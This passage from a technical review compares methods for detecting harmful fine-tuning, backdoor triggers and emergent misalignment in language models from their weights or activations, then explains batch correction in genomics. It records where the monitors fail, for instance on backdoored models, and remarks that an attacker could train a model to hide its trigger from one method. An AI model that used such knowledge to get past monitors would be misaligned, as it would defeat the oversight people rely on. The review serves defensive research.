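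The method can find a backdoor only if someone happens to use the trigger, which may be less than an auditor wants. Zhong and Raghunathan also used it for open-ended audits of three instruction-tuned models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They ran a million conversations through each model and had another language model describe what the most extreme conversations had in common. Emoji appeared in the descriptions of 26 directions for Qwen and one or two for the others. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of suitable replies, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent.

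These models differ in architecture, data and training method, so the audit can't attribute the emoji to a particular part of the training. The audit also missed the political content in OLMo's fine-tuning data, which made up between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of the examples but wasn't mentioned in any direction's description.

### Changing only the answers

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, did compare models, and trained many of them in matched pairs. Their monitor, TRACE, places an unknown model between harmful and harmless reference models:

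1. Fine-tune sets of reference models from the same base: one on compliance with harmful requests, one on refusals of harmful requests and one on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding.
2. Average the weight differences in the first set to get a harmful reference, μ_C. Average the other two sets separately, then take the midpoint of those averages as the harmless reference, μ_N.
3. Find the non-negative numbers *c* and *n* that bring *c*μ_C + *n*μ_N as close as possible to the unknown model's weight difference.
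4. Score the model as *s* = *c*/(*c* + *n*).

For example, if the best fit has *c* = 0.6 and *n* = 0.2, the score is 0.75. Doubling the weight difference doubles both numbers and leaves the score unchanged, so a model does not look more harmful just because training moved its weights further.

Bao and colleagues trained 760 adapters on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Within each model family, the score had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the share of harmful examples. The share mattered more than the number of examples, since quadrupling the dataset while keeping the share constant changed the score by only about 0.01 on average.

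A larger harmful share also means more harmful prompts, so the monitor might detect the subject of the training data. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts and ordinary examples, in the same order and with the same seed and settings. One model in each pair was trained on compliant answers to the harmful prompts, and the other on refusals. TRACE separated the two kinds of model with an average AUROC of 0.988.

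This is a much better control than any in Paul's experiment, but the answers differed in repetition as well as compliance. All the refusals came from eight fixed templates, while the compliant answers were varied. Repeated sentences are easy to learn, and this seems to have affected the sizes of the weight differences. When harmful prompts made up at least 75 per cent of the data, size alone perfectly separated the compliant models from the refusing ones. TRACE ignores overall size, but it could still detect the direction in which repetitive text moves the weights. The reference models learned from the same templates, which would make that direction easier to detect.

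TRACE also separates harmful models from models trained on ordinary tasks. Repetition can't explain this result, because the answers to ordinary tasks were varied too. But the two groups of models were trained on different prompts. A monitor that detected varied answers to harmful prompts, whether those answers complied or refused, would pass both tests. A test with refusals written individually for each prompt would rule this out.

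The monitor's average AUROC in four settings was:

| Setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Harmful against ordinary training, familiar data | 0.911 |
| Compliance against refusal, matched pairs | 0.988 |
| Harmful data from a different public dataset | 1.000 |
| Newly written harmful data and new ordinary tasks | 0.9998 |

Unfamiliar data probably only seemed easier because the models in the last two settings had at least 5 per cent harmful data, while other tests went down to 1 per cent. The AUROC against ordinary training was 0.718 with 1 per cent harmful data and 0.995 with 5 per cent.

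Bao and colleagues varied several nuisance factors one at a time, keeping the original references. They halved and doubled the number of steps, the adapter's rank and its scaling, and lowered and raised the learning rate. In every case, the score rose with the harmful share in almost the same order as before (correlations of 0.993 or more), but the scores themselves shifted. This matters for an auditor with one unknown model, who has no series to rank and so needs a threshold. A threshold that works for one recipe may be wrong for another. All these models were trained with SFT, so the experiments don't show whether the references would work for DPO.

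TRACE did badly on backdoors. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers when a prompt contained a trigger, and the finished attack worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The original monitor had an AUROC of 0.232, so it usually ranked backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. When at least a quarter of the training data was poisoned, the AUROC was 0.000. Adding a third reference, made from 24 backdoored models in each family, raised the overall AUROC to 0.721, but it ranged from 0.563 to 0.990 across families. The score therefore measures similarity to the harmful training in the references rather than harmfulness in general.

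Bao and colleagues also reported low scores for rival monitors, but they tested modified versions, so the scores are weak evidence about the original methods. Their version of Paul's classifier scored between 0.63 and 0.68, but it used only one layer and left out the direction features that Paul found most informative. Their version of WeightWatch scored between 0.57 and 0.66, but it used different matrices and classified whole models, which the original does not do.

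### Harmful training or any unusual training?

A monitor might respond to any unusual material in the training data. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tested this with a monitor that needs no labelled examples. The monitor runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 prompts, takes the difference between their activations at the last token in a middle layer, and passes it through a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. It then removes features thought to reflect style and uses the squared length of what remains as the score. The monitor flags a model if its score is well above that of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

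Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical examples and used the same hyperparameters for every mixture. The AUROC was 1.000 at every harmful share from 1 to 20 per cent, but about 0.5 when the added material was a harmless legal persona or random tokens. If the score reflected fine-tuning in general, the AUROC should have been high for these models too.

The controls leave some doubt. The harmful examples were medical, the persona was legal, and the monitor used prompts from the subject under study. If those prompts were all medical, the monitor might not have detected a change in how the model discusses law. Harmless but equally unusual medical advice would be a closer control.

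The AUROC also seems to compare scores for individual prompts rather than whole models, so the scores could perfectly separate even two models that differ only in seed. Parekh used several seeds but does not say how many, so it is hard to know how much independent evidence there is.

The separation also hardly changed with the amount of harmful data, which is another reason for caution. Parekh measured it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and found 3.28 with 1 per cent harmful data, 2.99 with 10 per cent and 3.67 with 20 per cent. If the monitor measured harmful training, its signal should usually be stronger with 20 times as much harmful data, as TRACE's is. The flat response would be easier to explain if all the contaminated models shared some other difference from the clean reference, although the persona and random-token models evidently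 lacked it.

The AUROC was also lower in other tests, at about 0.82 for one of the four base models and between 0.82 and 0.86 for models trained with rank-4 adapters. Bao and colleagues reconstructed CANARY from its description and compared whole models. Their version scored 0.55 with 1 per cent harmful data and never more than 0.80 against models trained on ordinary tasks. They used adapters, which probably makes detection harder, and their reconstruction may differ from the original. But the gap is large enough that Parekh's perfect scores need replication with many runs.

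### Predicting behaviour during training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that predicts what a model does, rather than what its training data contained. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Nghiem and colleagues measured it by asking each model 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o judge the answers. They called a model dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its usable answers were misaligned.

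The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues instructed the original model to show it and, separately, to show its opposite, and used the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts every ten steps and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turned these seven measurements into a predicted rate of misalignment.

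Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a separate forest for each of four base models on four datasets and tested it on three others, with three seeds for every combination. Across 468 saved models from 36 runs, the AUROC was 0.989. The monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, which is right because models saved from the same run are not independent.

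The three test datasets made an unbalanced comparison. Every model trained on number sequences meant to cause misalignment stayed below the threshold, while every training run on the other two datasets, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, eventually crossed it. Models trained on the number sequences therefore make up 156 of the 251 safe models, and a monitor could have identified those by recognizing the dataset. The other 95 were early models from runs that later became dangerous, and in those runs danger correlated with training length. The size of the activation change alone gave an AUROC of 0.959, though it missed 24 per cent of the dangerous models.

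A further experiment removed most of these differences. Nghiem and colleagues took a set of extreme-sports prompts paired with reckless answers and had GPT-4o write safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. They trained 12 models on each kind of answer, keeping the prompts and the rest of the recipe the same. Training on the safe answers moved the activations 72 per cent as far as training on the reckless ones in Llama, and 65 per cent as far in Qwen. But without further calibration, the monitor missed only 6.2 per cent of the dangerous models saved during training and wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of the safe ones. The models it missed all had misalignment rates between 6 and 8.4 per cent, close to the threshold.

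This is strong evidence that the monitor responds to the content of the answers and not just to the amount of training. The answers may still have differed in style, because GPT-4o wrote the safe ones and the reckless ones came from an existing dataset. But the safe answers were written separately for each prompt, unlike Bao and colleagues' refusals.

How well the monitor works depends heavily on its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration set and tested on it, the monitor missed 85 per cent of the dangerous Llama models and all the dangerous Qwen and Gemma models. Its success on financial advice and misinformation therefore probably depended on similar advice being in the calibration set. Adding the extreme-sports data made up for most of the loss. With no advice data in the calibration set, the monitor missed 68 per cent of dangerous models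 without the sports data and 7.6 per cent with it.

Changing the training method or the model's size also made the monitor less reliable. When training changed all the weights instead of an adapter, the monitor still ranked models well (AUROC of 0.93) but missed 22 per cent of the dangerous ones because its threshold was too high. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on the smaller models and applied it to Qwen with 14 billion parameters, it missed every dangerous model. Calibrating it on the larger Qwen model reduced the misses to 16 per cent.

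Training length was easier to handle. Over 626 steps of harmless training, movement along the main direction of change kept growing, and an alarm based on it alone wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the saved models. Nghiem and colleagues then gave a classifier the number of steps too, and added long harmless runs to its calibration data. The classifier caught every dangerous model in the long test runs and wrongly flagged at most 2.8 per cent of the harmless ones in any model family. A nuisance factor therefore causes fewer errors when the monitor is given its value and calibrated on harmless models with similar values, although an outside auditor may not know how long a model was trained.

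### Which factors each comparison controlled

In the table, a factor counts as varied if it took several values under each objective. Such variation does not necessarily favour one objective. The last column lists other possible explanations for a successful result.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Varied | Confounded or uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul: healthy against DPO | Base model, adapter rank | None shown to be balanced | Method, seed |
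| Paul: two DPO objectives | Base model, method, hyperparameters, seed | Number of steps | Prompts, run-to-run noise |
| Zhong and Raghunathan: triggered against ordinary prompts | The whole model | Kind of trigger and training method, across models | Unusual wording of triggers |
| Bao and colleagues: harmful against ordinary training | Base model, method, main hyperparameters | Seed; steps, learning rate, rank and scaling in separate tests | Prompts, data source |
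| Bao and colleagues: compliance against refusal | Prompts, order, seed and settings within each pair | Share of harmful prompts | Variety of answers |
| Parekh: contaminated against clean | Base model, subject, hyperparameters | Share of harmful data, seed | Run-to-run noise, if prompts are the unit |
| Nghiem and colleagues: three test datasets | Method, adapter rank, number of examples | Seed | Dataset, number of steps |
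| Nghiem and colleagues: reckless against safe sports answers | Prompts, recipe apart from the answers | Seed, number of steps | Source and style of answers |

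## What does subtracting a reference model remove?

Most of the monitors described so far begin by subtracting the base model's weights or activations. This is the simplest correction in use, but it removes less than it may seem to. Suppose the auditor's two models have weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and started from the same base *B*. Then

(*W*₁ − *B*) − (*W*₂ − *B*) = *W*₁ − *W*₂.

Subtracting a shared base changes only the baseline μ. The objective effect *O*, the nuisance effect *N*, the interaction *I* and the noise ε all remain. The difference between the models therefore stays the same, including the effect of training one for 2,000 steps and the other for 200.

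If the models have different bases, the choice of base is a nuisance factor. Subtracting each model's own base removes the weights it inherited, but it doesn't remove the interaction between base and fine-tuning, because the same fine-tuning can change two bases in different ways.

The reference can also be another fine-tuned model. Subtracting it from the suspect leaves their differences in *O*, *N*, *I* and ε. A term cancels only if it is the same in both models. Subtraction can even add a nuisance, such as the hardware effect that appeared when Chen and colleagues measured a base model and DPO models on different types of GPU.

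### Models with a common ancestor

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) claim in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* that models with a common ancestor carry less nuisance variation. They define a Model Tree as an ancestor and all the models fine-tuned from it, directly or through other models.

To test the claim, they trained a small image classifier for one pass through pictures of 25 classes. They then trained 500 networks from its weights, each on 25 classes drawn at random from another 50. They trained 500 more on the same kind of task, each from its own random starting weights. A linear classifier then predicted from each network's weights which of the 50 classes that network had learned. Its accuracy was 0.844 for the networks with a common start and 0.502 for the others, where guessing would give 0.5.

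Adding models from other trees to the classifier's training set lowered its accuracy on the first tree, from 0.844 to 0.752 with a second tree and to 0.724 with four.

A common ancestor helps even a monitor that uses raw weights, since Horwitz and colleagues did not subtract anything in this experiment. The 500 related networks shared their starting weights and a little pre-training, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. The pre-training probably did, since Kwok and colleagues found that networks diverge most easily at the very start of training.

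An auditor can often find a model's ancestor. Of about 250,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose listings name the model they were trained from, half belonged to 20 family trees. Models without a listed origin may be harder to trace.

### Networks without common coordinates

Networks with separate random starts are hard to compare because their neurons have no fixed order. Suppose a layer computes φ(*Wx* + *b*), where φ acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by *V*. Let *P* be a permutation matrix, which puts the neurons in a different order. Replace *W* with *PW*, *b* with *Pb* and *V* with *VP*ᵀ. The output is then

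*VP*ᵀφ(*PWx* + *Pb*) = *VP*ᵀ*P*φ(*Wx* + *b*) = *V*φ(*Wx* + *b*),

exactly as before. A layer with only ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders.

Subtracting a network from a copy of itself with the neurons reordered gives a large weight difference, even though the two behave identically. In independently trained networks, random initialization helps determine which neuron takes on which role, so neuron order is part of the run-to-run noise ε. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly inherit its neuron order, so a given position in their weight matrices usually plays the same role in each model.

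Researchers can try to align two networks before comparing them. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) matched the neurons and attention heads of two separately trained base models. Using this match, it transferred a weight difference from one to the other without further training. Reordering neurons and heads is not the only way to change the weights of a transformer, the architecture of current language models, without changing its output. One can also rotate the vectors that pass between layers if the surrounding weights are rotated to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) accounted for these symmetries and aligned independently trained GPT-2 models well enough to blend their weights with little or no rise in error. Language models still seem harder to align than vision models,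 according to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026).

### Reference subtraction in trojan detection

Competitions to detect trojans (another name for backdoors) tested both subtraction and alignment. In most rounds of TrojAI, a US government research programme, participants received networks labelled as clean or backdoored and had to classify new ones. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treated every weight as a feature. They selected the 1,000 weights that best separated the labelled networks, rescaled each weight matrix by its standard deviation, and trained a logistic regression. They also subtracted the weights of the pre-trained ancestor when the networks shared one.

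Subtracting the ancestor raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object-detection round, from 0.97 to 0.99 in an image-recognition round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. In another object-detection round, the test networks had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the labelled networks. The AUROC there was 0.55 without subtraction and 0.52 with it. Subtraction could not remove that shift, because the shift did not come from the ancestor.

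For networks that started from random weights, Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each matrix by size, which gives the same result whatever order the neurons are in. On four image tasks from another competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87, from 0.71 to 1.00 and from 0.44 to 0.90, and left the fourth at 1.00. But it reduced the AUROC for all three types of network that had a pre-trained ancestor, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80. Sorting discards the position of each weight, and in related networks the positions carry information.

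Huster and colleagues point out that subtracting one reference from every network shifts them all by the same amount, so it can't make two groups linearly separable if they weren't before. The subtraction still made their classifier more accurate.

### Siblings and learned references

In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) investigated why the choice of reference matters. They used Model Jungle, a collection by Horwitz and colleagues that includes 4,000 image classifiers from four trees. Each classifier learned 50 of 100 image classes. For each class, the monitor had to predict whether the classifier had learned it, so guessing would be right half the time.

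The monitor multiplies one layer's weight matrix *W* by a set of learned vectors *U*, called probes, and passes the result to a small network. Shin and colleagues replaced *W* with its displacement from the base weights *W*₀:

Δ = *W* − *W*₀.

They did the same for two Gram matrices, which contain the dot products between the columns or rows of *W*:

Δ_H = *W*ᵀ*W* − *W*₀ᵀ*W*₀ and Δ_Z = *WW*ᵀ − *W*₀*W*₀ᵀ.

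These record something about what the layer learned. Let *H* be the layer's inputs, *G* the gradient of the training error with respect to those inputs, and η the learning rate. When η is small, one step of ordinary gradient descent changes *W*ᵀ*W* by about −η(*GH*ᵀ + *HG*ᵀ), so the change reflects how the inputs would have to move to reduce the error. The base does not cancel completely here. Expanding the first formula gives

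Δ_H = *W*₀ᵀΔ + Δᵀ*W*₀ + ΔᵀΔ,

in which the base still multiplies the displacement.

Shin and colleagues tried two other references: the mean of the sibling models in the training set, and a learned matrix *W*\* = *W*₀ + *C*, where *C* corrects for changes that the siblings have in common. They started *W*\* at the siblings' mean and adjusted it together with the monitor to improve the predictions. *W*\* replaces *W*₀ in the formulas. The table gives the accuracies in per cent. ResNet is a convolutional network, and the other three are vision transformers with the same architecture but different pre-training.

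| Tree | Raw weights | Random matrix subtracted | Base subtracted | Siblings' mean subtracted | Learned reference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.09 | 91.19 | 96.82 | 95.36 | 97.33 |
| SupViT | 92.41 | 92.28 | 95.93 | 95.47 | 96.51 |
| MAE | 81.24 | 82.46 | 83.84 | 84.80 | 85.24 |
| DINO | 77.88 | 76.82 | 77.89 | 77.84 | 79.11 |

On average, subtracting the base accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement. For ResNet, the raw-weight result comes from a different layer than the others, but when Shin and colleagues used the same layer throughout, subtracting the base still raised accuracy from 91.73 to 96.50 per cent. The learned reference reached 96.51 per cent at that layer, almost no improvement over subtracting the base.

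Tested separately on DINO, subtracting the base improved the monitor that used *W* alone (from 68.29 to 69.47 per cent) but made both Gram versions worse (from 72.16 to 70.48 and from 72.23 to 71.77). The learned reference improved all three. The DINO siblings may have moved in a common direction that base subtraction left in place, since their mean was 4.0 per cent away from the base, compared with 1.6 to 2.1 per cent in the other trees. That may not explain why base subtraction did poorly, though, because subtracting the siblings' mean would have removed the common movement, and it didn't help either.

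The small size of these movements suggests why subtraction helps. Raw weights consist mostly of the base, and the monitor has to find small differences on top of it. Subtracting the base just adds a constant to the monitor's input, since (*W* − *W*₀)*U* = *WU* − *W*₀*U*, so the monitor could in principle learn to ignore the base. To test this, Shin and colleagues gave the raw-weight monitor an adjustable constant. When the constant started at zero, accuracy on ResNet was 91.11 per cent, no better than before. When it started at the value that corresponds to subtracting the siblings' mean, accuracy was 96.70 per cent. The raw weights contained the information, but the monitor did not learn to use it without a good starting point.

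The siblings' mean contains the base plus the average effect of fine-tuning. If the siblings are the whole collection under comparison, subtracting their mean removes only μ. If they are a different group, it also subtracts that group's average objective and nuisance effects. For example, if all the siblings were trained with SFT and the suspect with DPO, the suspect's result would include the difference between the two methods. Batch centring in genomics instead subtracts a separate mean for each batch.

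The learned reference has the same limitation, because it is one matrix for the whole tree and subtracting it leaves the differences between siblings unchanged. These include differences in learning rate, learning rate schedule, weight decay and number of passes through the data, all of which Horwitz and colleagues varied at random. Since these settings were unrelated to the classes, they made prediction harder without biasing it. If they had been confounded with the classes, the monitor could have used them to raise its accuracy, and the training of *W*\* would not have discouraged this.

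The siblings must also belong to the same tree. When Shin and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of each tree's training models with similar ones from other trees, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Part of that loss may have come from training the monitor on the wrong models. Simple clustering of the weights recovered the correct trees every time, so an auditor might avoid this problem even without documentation. A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so it has no base to subtract.

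### A model trained toward the opposite behaviour

Contrastive weight arithmetic uses a reference that has been through fine-tuning too. An investigator trains one copy of the base on answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and another on answers that show its opposite. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first gives a direction:

*w* = θ₊ − θ₋.

Subtracting the reference model removes the base. It also removes *N*, including the effects of training length and method, if both copies had the same prompts and recipe. The result still contains the difference between the two objectives, any difference in how the recipe affected them, and the noise from both runs. Differences in tone or length between the two sets of answers remain too, because they come with the objective.

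Adding the direction to a model's weights changed how sycophantic the model was, including on questions unlike those in the training data.

To monitor a suspect model, an investigator computes the cosine between *w* and the model's weight difference from the base model. In experiments with a direction for "evil" behaviour, the cosine was higher for models fine-tuned on data that causes emergent misalignment than for those fine-tuned on control data, with a few exceptions. The test did not require a prompt that made a model misbehave.

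This corrects only the direction, so the suspect's weight difference still contains its own nuisance effects. Suppose the suspect has moved 3 units along *w* because of its objective and 4 units at right angles to *w* because of its recipe. The cosine is 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6. If a different recipe had moved it 8 units at right angles, the cosine would be about 0.35 with the same objective. A recipe that moved the model along *w* would raise the cosine and could cause a false alarm.

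### A population of clean fine-tunes

An auditor can also ask whether a measurement is unusual for a fine-tuned model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this approach to find trigger phrases without running the suspect model. The test models answered questions about capital cities, but agreed with the user's wrong guess if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method works as follows:

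1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's, for matrices that process a layer's input. Call the result *D*.
2. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, let *x*ₖ be the input that the layer receives for that token in the base model. Score the token by the length of *Dx*ₖ, averaged over the matrices.
3. Compute the same scores for every pair of models in a set of at least five clean fine-tunes. Record each token's mean score *m*ₖ and standard deviation *s*ₖ.
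4. Standardize the suspect's score as *z*ₖ = (score − *m*ₖ)/*s*ₖ.
5. Take each token's highest *z* in any of the early layers, and report the top token that is a word or a substantial part of one.

Some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning, so step 4 standardizes the scores. Before standardization, the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Subtracting a clean model's weights in step 1 doesn't solve this, because each score is a length, which is never negative, and tokens that respond strongly to most weight changes still score highly. Subtracting *m*ₖ removes each token's baseline, and dividing by *s*ₖ compares what is left with the usual variation between clean runs.

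The method found part of the trigger in all three backdoored models in one test with standardization, and in none without it. In a later test with new triggers, the token it picked from a vocabulary of about 50,000 belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method worked even when the clean models had not learned the same task. But none of the models had more than half a billion parameters, and Khilar quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex networks. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it by penalizing the trigger's score during training.

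The method can also flag a model as backdoored if its highest *z* exceeds a threshold set on clean models. This test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because of how they were trained. They scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, and both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

A likely explanation is that clean fine-tunes share a common change, *c*, which cancels when one is subtracted from another. If a lower learning rate shrinks this change to *c*/4 in the suspect model, subtracting the reference leaves −3*c*/4, which is absent from the differences between the clean pairs used for standardization. Khilar therefore rescaled each model's weight difference from the base so that its size was typical of clean models, then compared it with the reference. None of the six clean models then exceeded the threshold, and the monitor still flagged every backdoored model in the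 test.

Rescaling works for a nuisance factor that mainly changes the size of the weight difference. A suspect model trained with DPO may also differ from SFT models in the direction of its weight difference, which rescaling can't correct. To cancel the effect of the training method, an auditor would need matched controls, which are clean models trained the same way as the suspect. An auditor who doesn't know the suspect's training recipe can't train them.

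## How do batch-correction methods from genomics work?

Unlike subtracting a reference model, batch correction estimates the nuisance effect from a whole collection of samples. Geneticists developed it for gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is in each sample. Laboratories measure this activity by the amount of RNA a gene produces, and for years they mostly used microarrays, chips that carry probes for thousands of genes. The result is a table with one row per sample and one column per gene.

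Batch effects appear in these tables even after careful laboratory work. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes experiments in which they accounted for up to 40 per cent of the variance, although one operator used the same reagents in the same laboratory, at controlled temperature and humidity. A batch can raise the readings for some genes, lower them for others and leave the rest unchanged, so rescaling whole samples doesn't remove its effect. The methods below therefore estimate a separate batch effect for each gene.

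### Centring each batch

The simplest method subtracts the batch's average from every measurement in the batch:

corrected *Y* = *Y* − (average of *Y* in the same batch).

This assumes that the batches contain the same mixture of groups, so that their averages would be equal if there were no batch effects.

Suppose a laboratory measures one gene in eight samples without noise. The gene's true level is 4 units higher in group B than in group A, and every reading in batch 2 is 10 units too high. Batch 1 contains three samples from group A and one from group B, and batch 2 contains one from group A and three from group B.

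| Samples | Raw | After centring | After two-way correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, three from group A | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Batch 1, one from group B | 14 | 3 | 14 |
| Batch 2, one from group A | 20 | −3 | 10 |
| Batch 2, three from group B | 24 | 1 | 14 |
| **Average of B minus average of A** | **9** | **3** | **4** |

The raw gap is 9 because the uneven mixture of groups adds half of the batch shift to the true gap of 4.

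Centring subtracts each batch's average, which is 11 for batch 1 and 23 for batch 2. These averages differ by 12 instead of 10 because batch 2 has more samples from the group with the higher level. Centring removes this real difference along with the batch effect, so the gap between the groups shrinks to 3. If each batch had contained two samples from each group, centring would have recovered the true gap.

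### Estimating group and batch together

The two-way model avoids this error by estimating the group effect *O* and the batch effect *N* at the same time:

*Y* = μ + *O* + *N* + ε.

It chooses the values that make the sum of the squared errors ε as small as possible. With two groups, this amounts to comparing them within each batch and averaging the results. If batch *i* contains *a*ᵢ samples from group A and *b*ᵢ from group B, and their averages differ by *d*ᵢ, the estimated gap is

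Σ*w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1/(1/*a*ᵢ + 1/*b*ᵢ).

In the example, the gap between the groups is 14 − 10 = 4 in batch 1 and 24 − 20 = 4 in batch 2, so the estimate is 4. The remaining difference between the batches is 10, and subtracting it from batch 2 gives the last column of the table. A batch with samples from only one group has no gap to measure, so it gets no weight in the estimate.

The two-way model doesn't need balanced batches, but it assumes that a batch shifts both groups by the same amount. Suppose conditions in batch 2 also doubled the gap between the groups, from 4 to 8. The model's estimate of the gap would then be 6, which is wrong for both batches. The equation leaves out this change in the gap between batches, which is the interaction *I*.

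Analysts often fit such models with limma, a software package that runs the same regression for every gene.

### ComBat

The two-way model estimates each gene's batch effect from that gene alone, so the estimate is mostly noise if a batch contains only a few samples. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007 because most microarray studies were too small for the existing methods, according to the abstract in Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*. ComBat improves each gene's estimate by using information from all the others.

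Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, give the model for a single gene in batch *i* as

*Y* = α + *X*β + γᵢ + δᵢε.

Here α is the gene's overall level and *X*β is the effect of the sample's group. The batch does two things: γᵢ shifts the readings up or down, and δᵢ stretches or compresses their scatter. ComBat estimates and removes both as follows:

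1. Fit a two-way model to each gene. Subtract the gene's overall level and group effect from its measurements, then divide by the gene's standard deviation σ. Call the result *Z*. All genes are now on the same scale.
2. For each gene, calculate the mean and variance of *Z* within each batch. The mean is a first estimate of the shift, γ̂ᵢ.
3. Examine how these estimates vary across all the genes in the batch. ComBat treats the shifts as draws from a normal distribution with mean γ̄ᵢ and variance τᵢ², and the variances as draws from another standard distribution, the inverse gamma.
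4. Move each gene's estimates towards the values that are typical of the batch.
5. Subtract the adjusted shift from *Z*, divide by the adjusted δᵢ, multiply by σ, and add back the gene's overall level and group effect.

Step 4 is called shrinkage. *iComBat* gives the formula for the adjusted shift as

γᵢ* = (*n*ᵢτᵢ²γ̂ᵢ + δᵢ²γ̄ᵢ) / (*n*ᵢτᵢ² + δᵢ²),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of samples in the batch and δᵢ² is the adjusted variance. The adjusted variance depends in turn on the adjusted shift, so ComBat recalculates the two until they settle.

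Suppose a gene appears to have shifted by 2 in a batch where the average shift is 0.5, with τᵢ² = 0.25 and δᵢ² = 1. If the batch has four samples, the gene's own estimate and the batch average get equal weight, and the adjusted shift is 1.25. If it has 40 samples, the gene's own estimate gets ten times as much weight as the average, and the adjusted shift is 1.86.

The distributions in step 3 are a Bayesian prior, which describes the values that are plausible before looking at a particular gene. ComBat estimates this prior from the data, so statisticians call the approach empirical Bayes. It assumes that one gene's batch effect is a reasonable guide to another's, so a gene whose true batch effect is unusual will receive too little correction in a small batch.

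Zhang and colleagues added two options. One corrects only the shift, for batches that have good reason to differ in scatter. For example, patients vary more than cells in a controlled laboratory experiment. The other leaves a chosen reference batch unchanged and adjusts all the other batches to match it.

Chen, Grennan and colleagues (2011), in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*, tested six programs and found that ComBat beat the other five on most measures. But *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* suggests that ComBat may remove too much. It removed 48 per cent of the variance from the dataset with the clearest batch effects and 49 per cent from a dataset with little sign of any. Harman, a rival method, removed 37 and 17 per cent respectively. This comparison comes from Harman's own developers, and nobody knows how much of the variance in these datasets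 was biological. Still, two datasets with such different batch effects are unlikely to need the same amount of correction.

### Modelling the batch or handing on cleaned data

An analyst can either include a batch term in the model that compares the groups, or subtract the estimated batch effect first and then analyse the "cleaned" data as if the batches had never existed. Subtracting first is convenient, particularly when different people prepare and analyse the data, but it can make the results look more certain than they are.

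In the worked example, both ways give a gap of 4. Suppose the measurements contain noise with variance σ². In the two-way model, the estimated gap has variance σ²/Σ*w*ᵢ. Each batch has a weight of 1/(1/3 + 1/1) = 0.75, so the variance is σ²/1.5. An analyst who receives only the cleaned data would count four A samples and four B samples and calculate a variance of σ²/2, which makes the standard error about 13 per cent too small. Collecting more samples in the same proportions would not correct this, because both variances would shrink at the same rate.

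Any mistake in the estimated batch effect shifts every sample in the batch by the same amount. A second analyst who works with the corrected data can't see this shared error and treats the samples as independent.

Nygaard and colleagues showed how much this can matter by reanalysing a comparison between a multiple sclerosis drug and a generic version. The data came from 17 chips with up to six samples each, and several chips held samples for only one drug. After correcting the data with ComBat, they found 2,011 genes that seemed to respond differently to the two drugs. When they left the data uncorrected and included batch as a variable in the limma model, they found 11. Both analyses used a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, so about one in twenty of the selected genes should be a false positive.

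Nobody knows how many genes truly differ between the groups, so the gap between 2,011 and 11 doesn't prove which analysis was right. To test the method, Nygaard and colleagues replaced the measurements with random numbers and kept the same batches and groups. Cleaning these numbers with ComBat and then comparing the groups still produced too many small p-values, even though the random numbers contained no real group differences. In another dataset, where all three batches contained both groups, the two analyses were closer, with 1,003 genes found after cleaning and 377 with the batch in the model.

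Nygaard and colleagues recommend including batch as a variable in the statistical model wherever possible. The limma package has a function that removes batch effects from the data, but it comes with a warning not to use it before fitting a linear model. Nygaard and colleagues suspect that many users ignore this warning.

### Finding factors that nobody recorded

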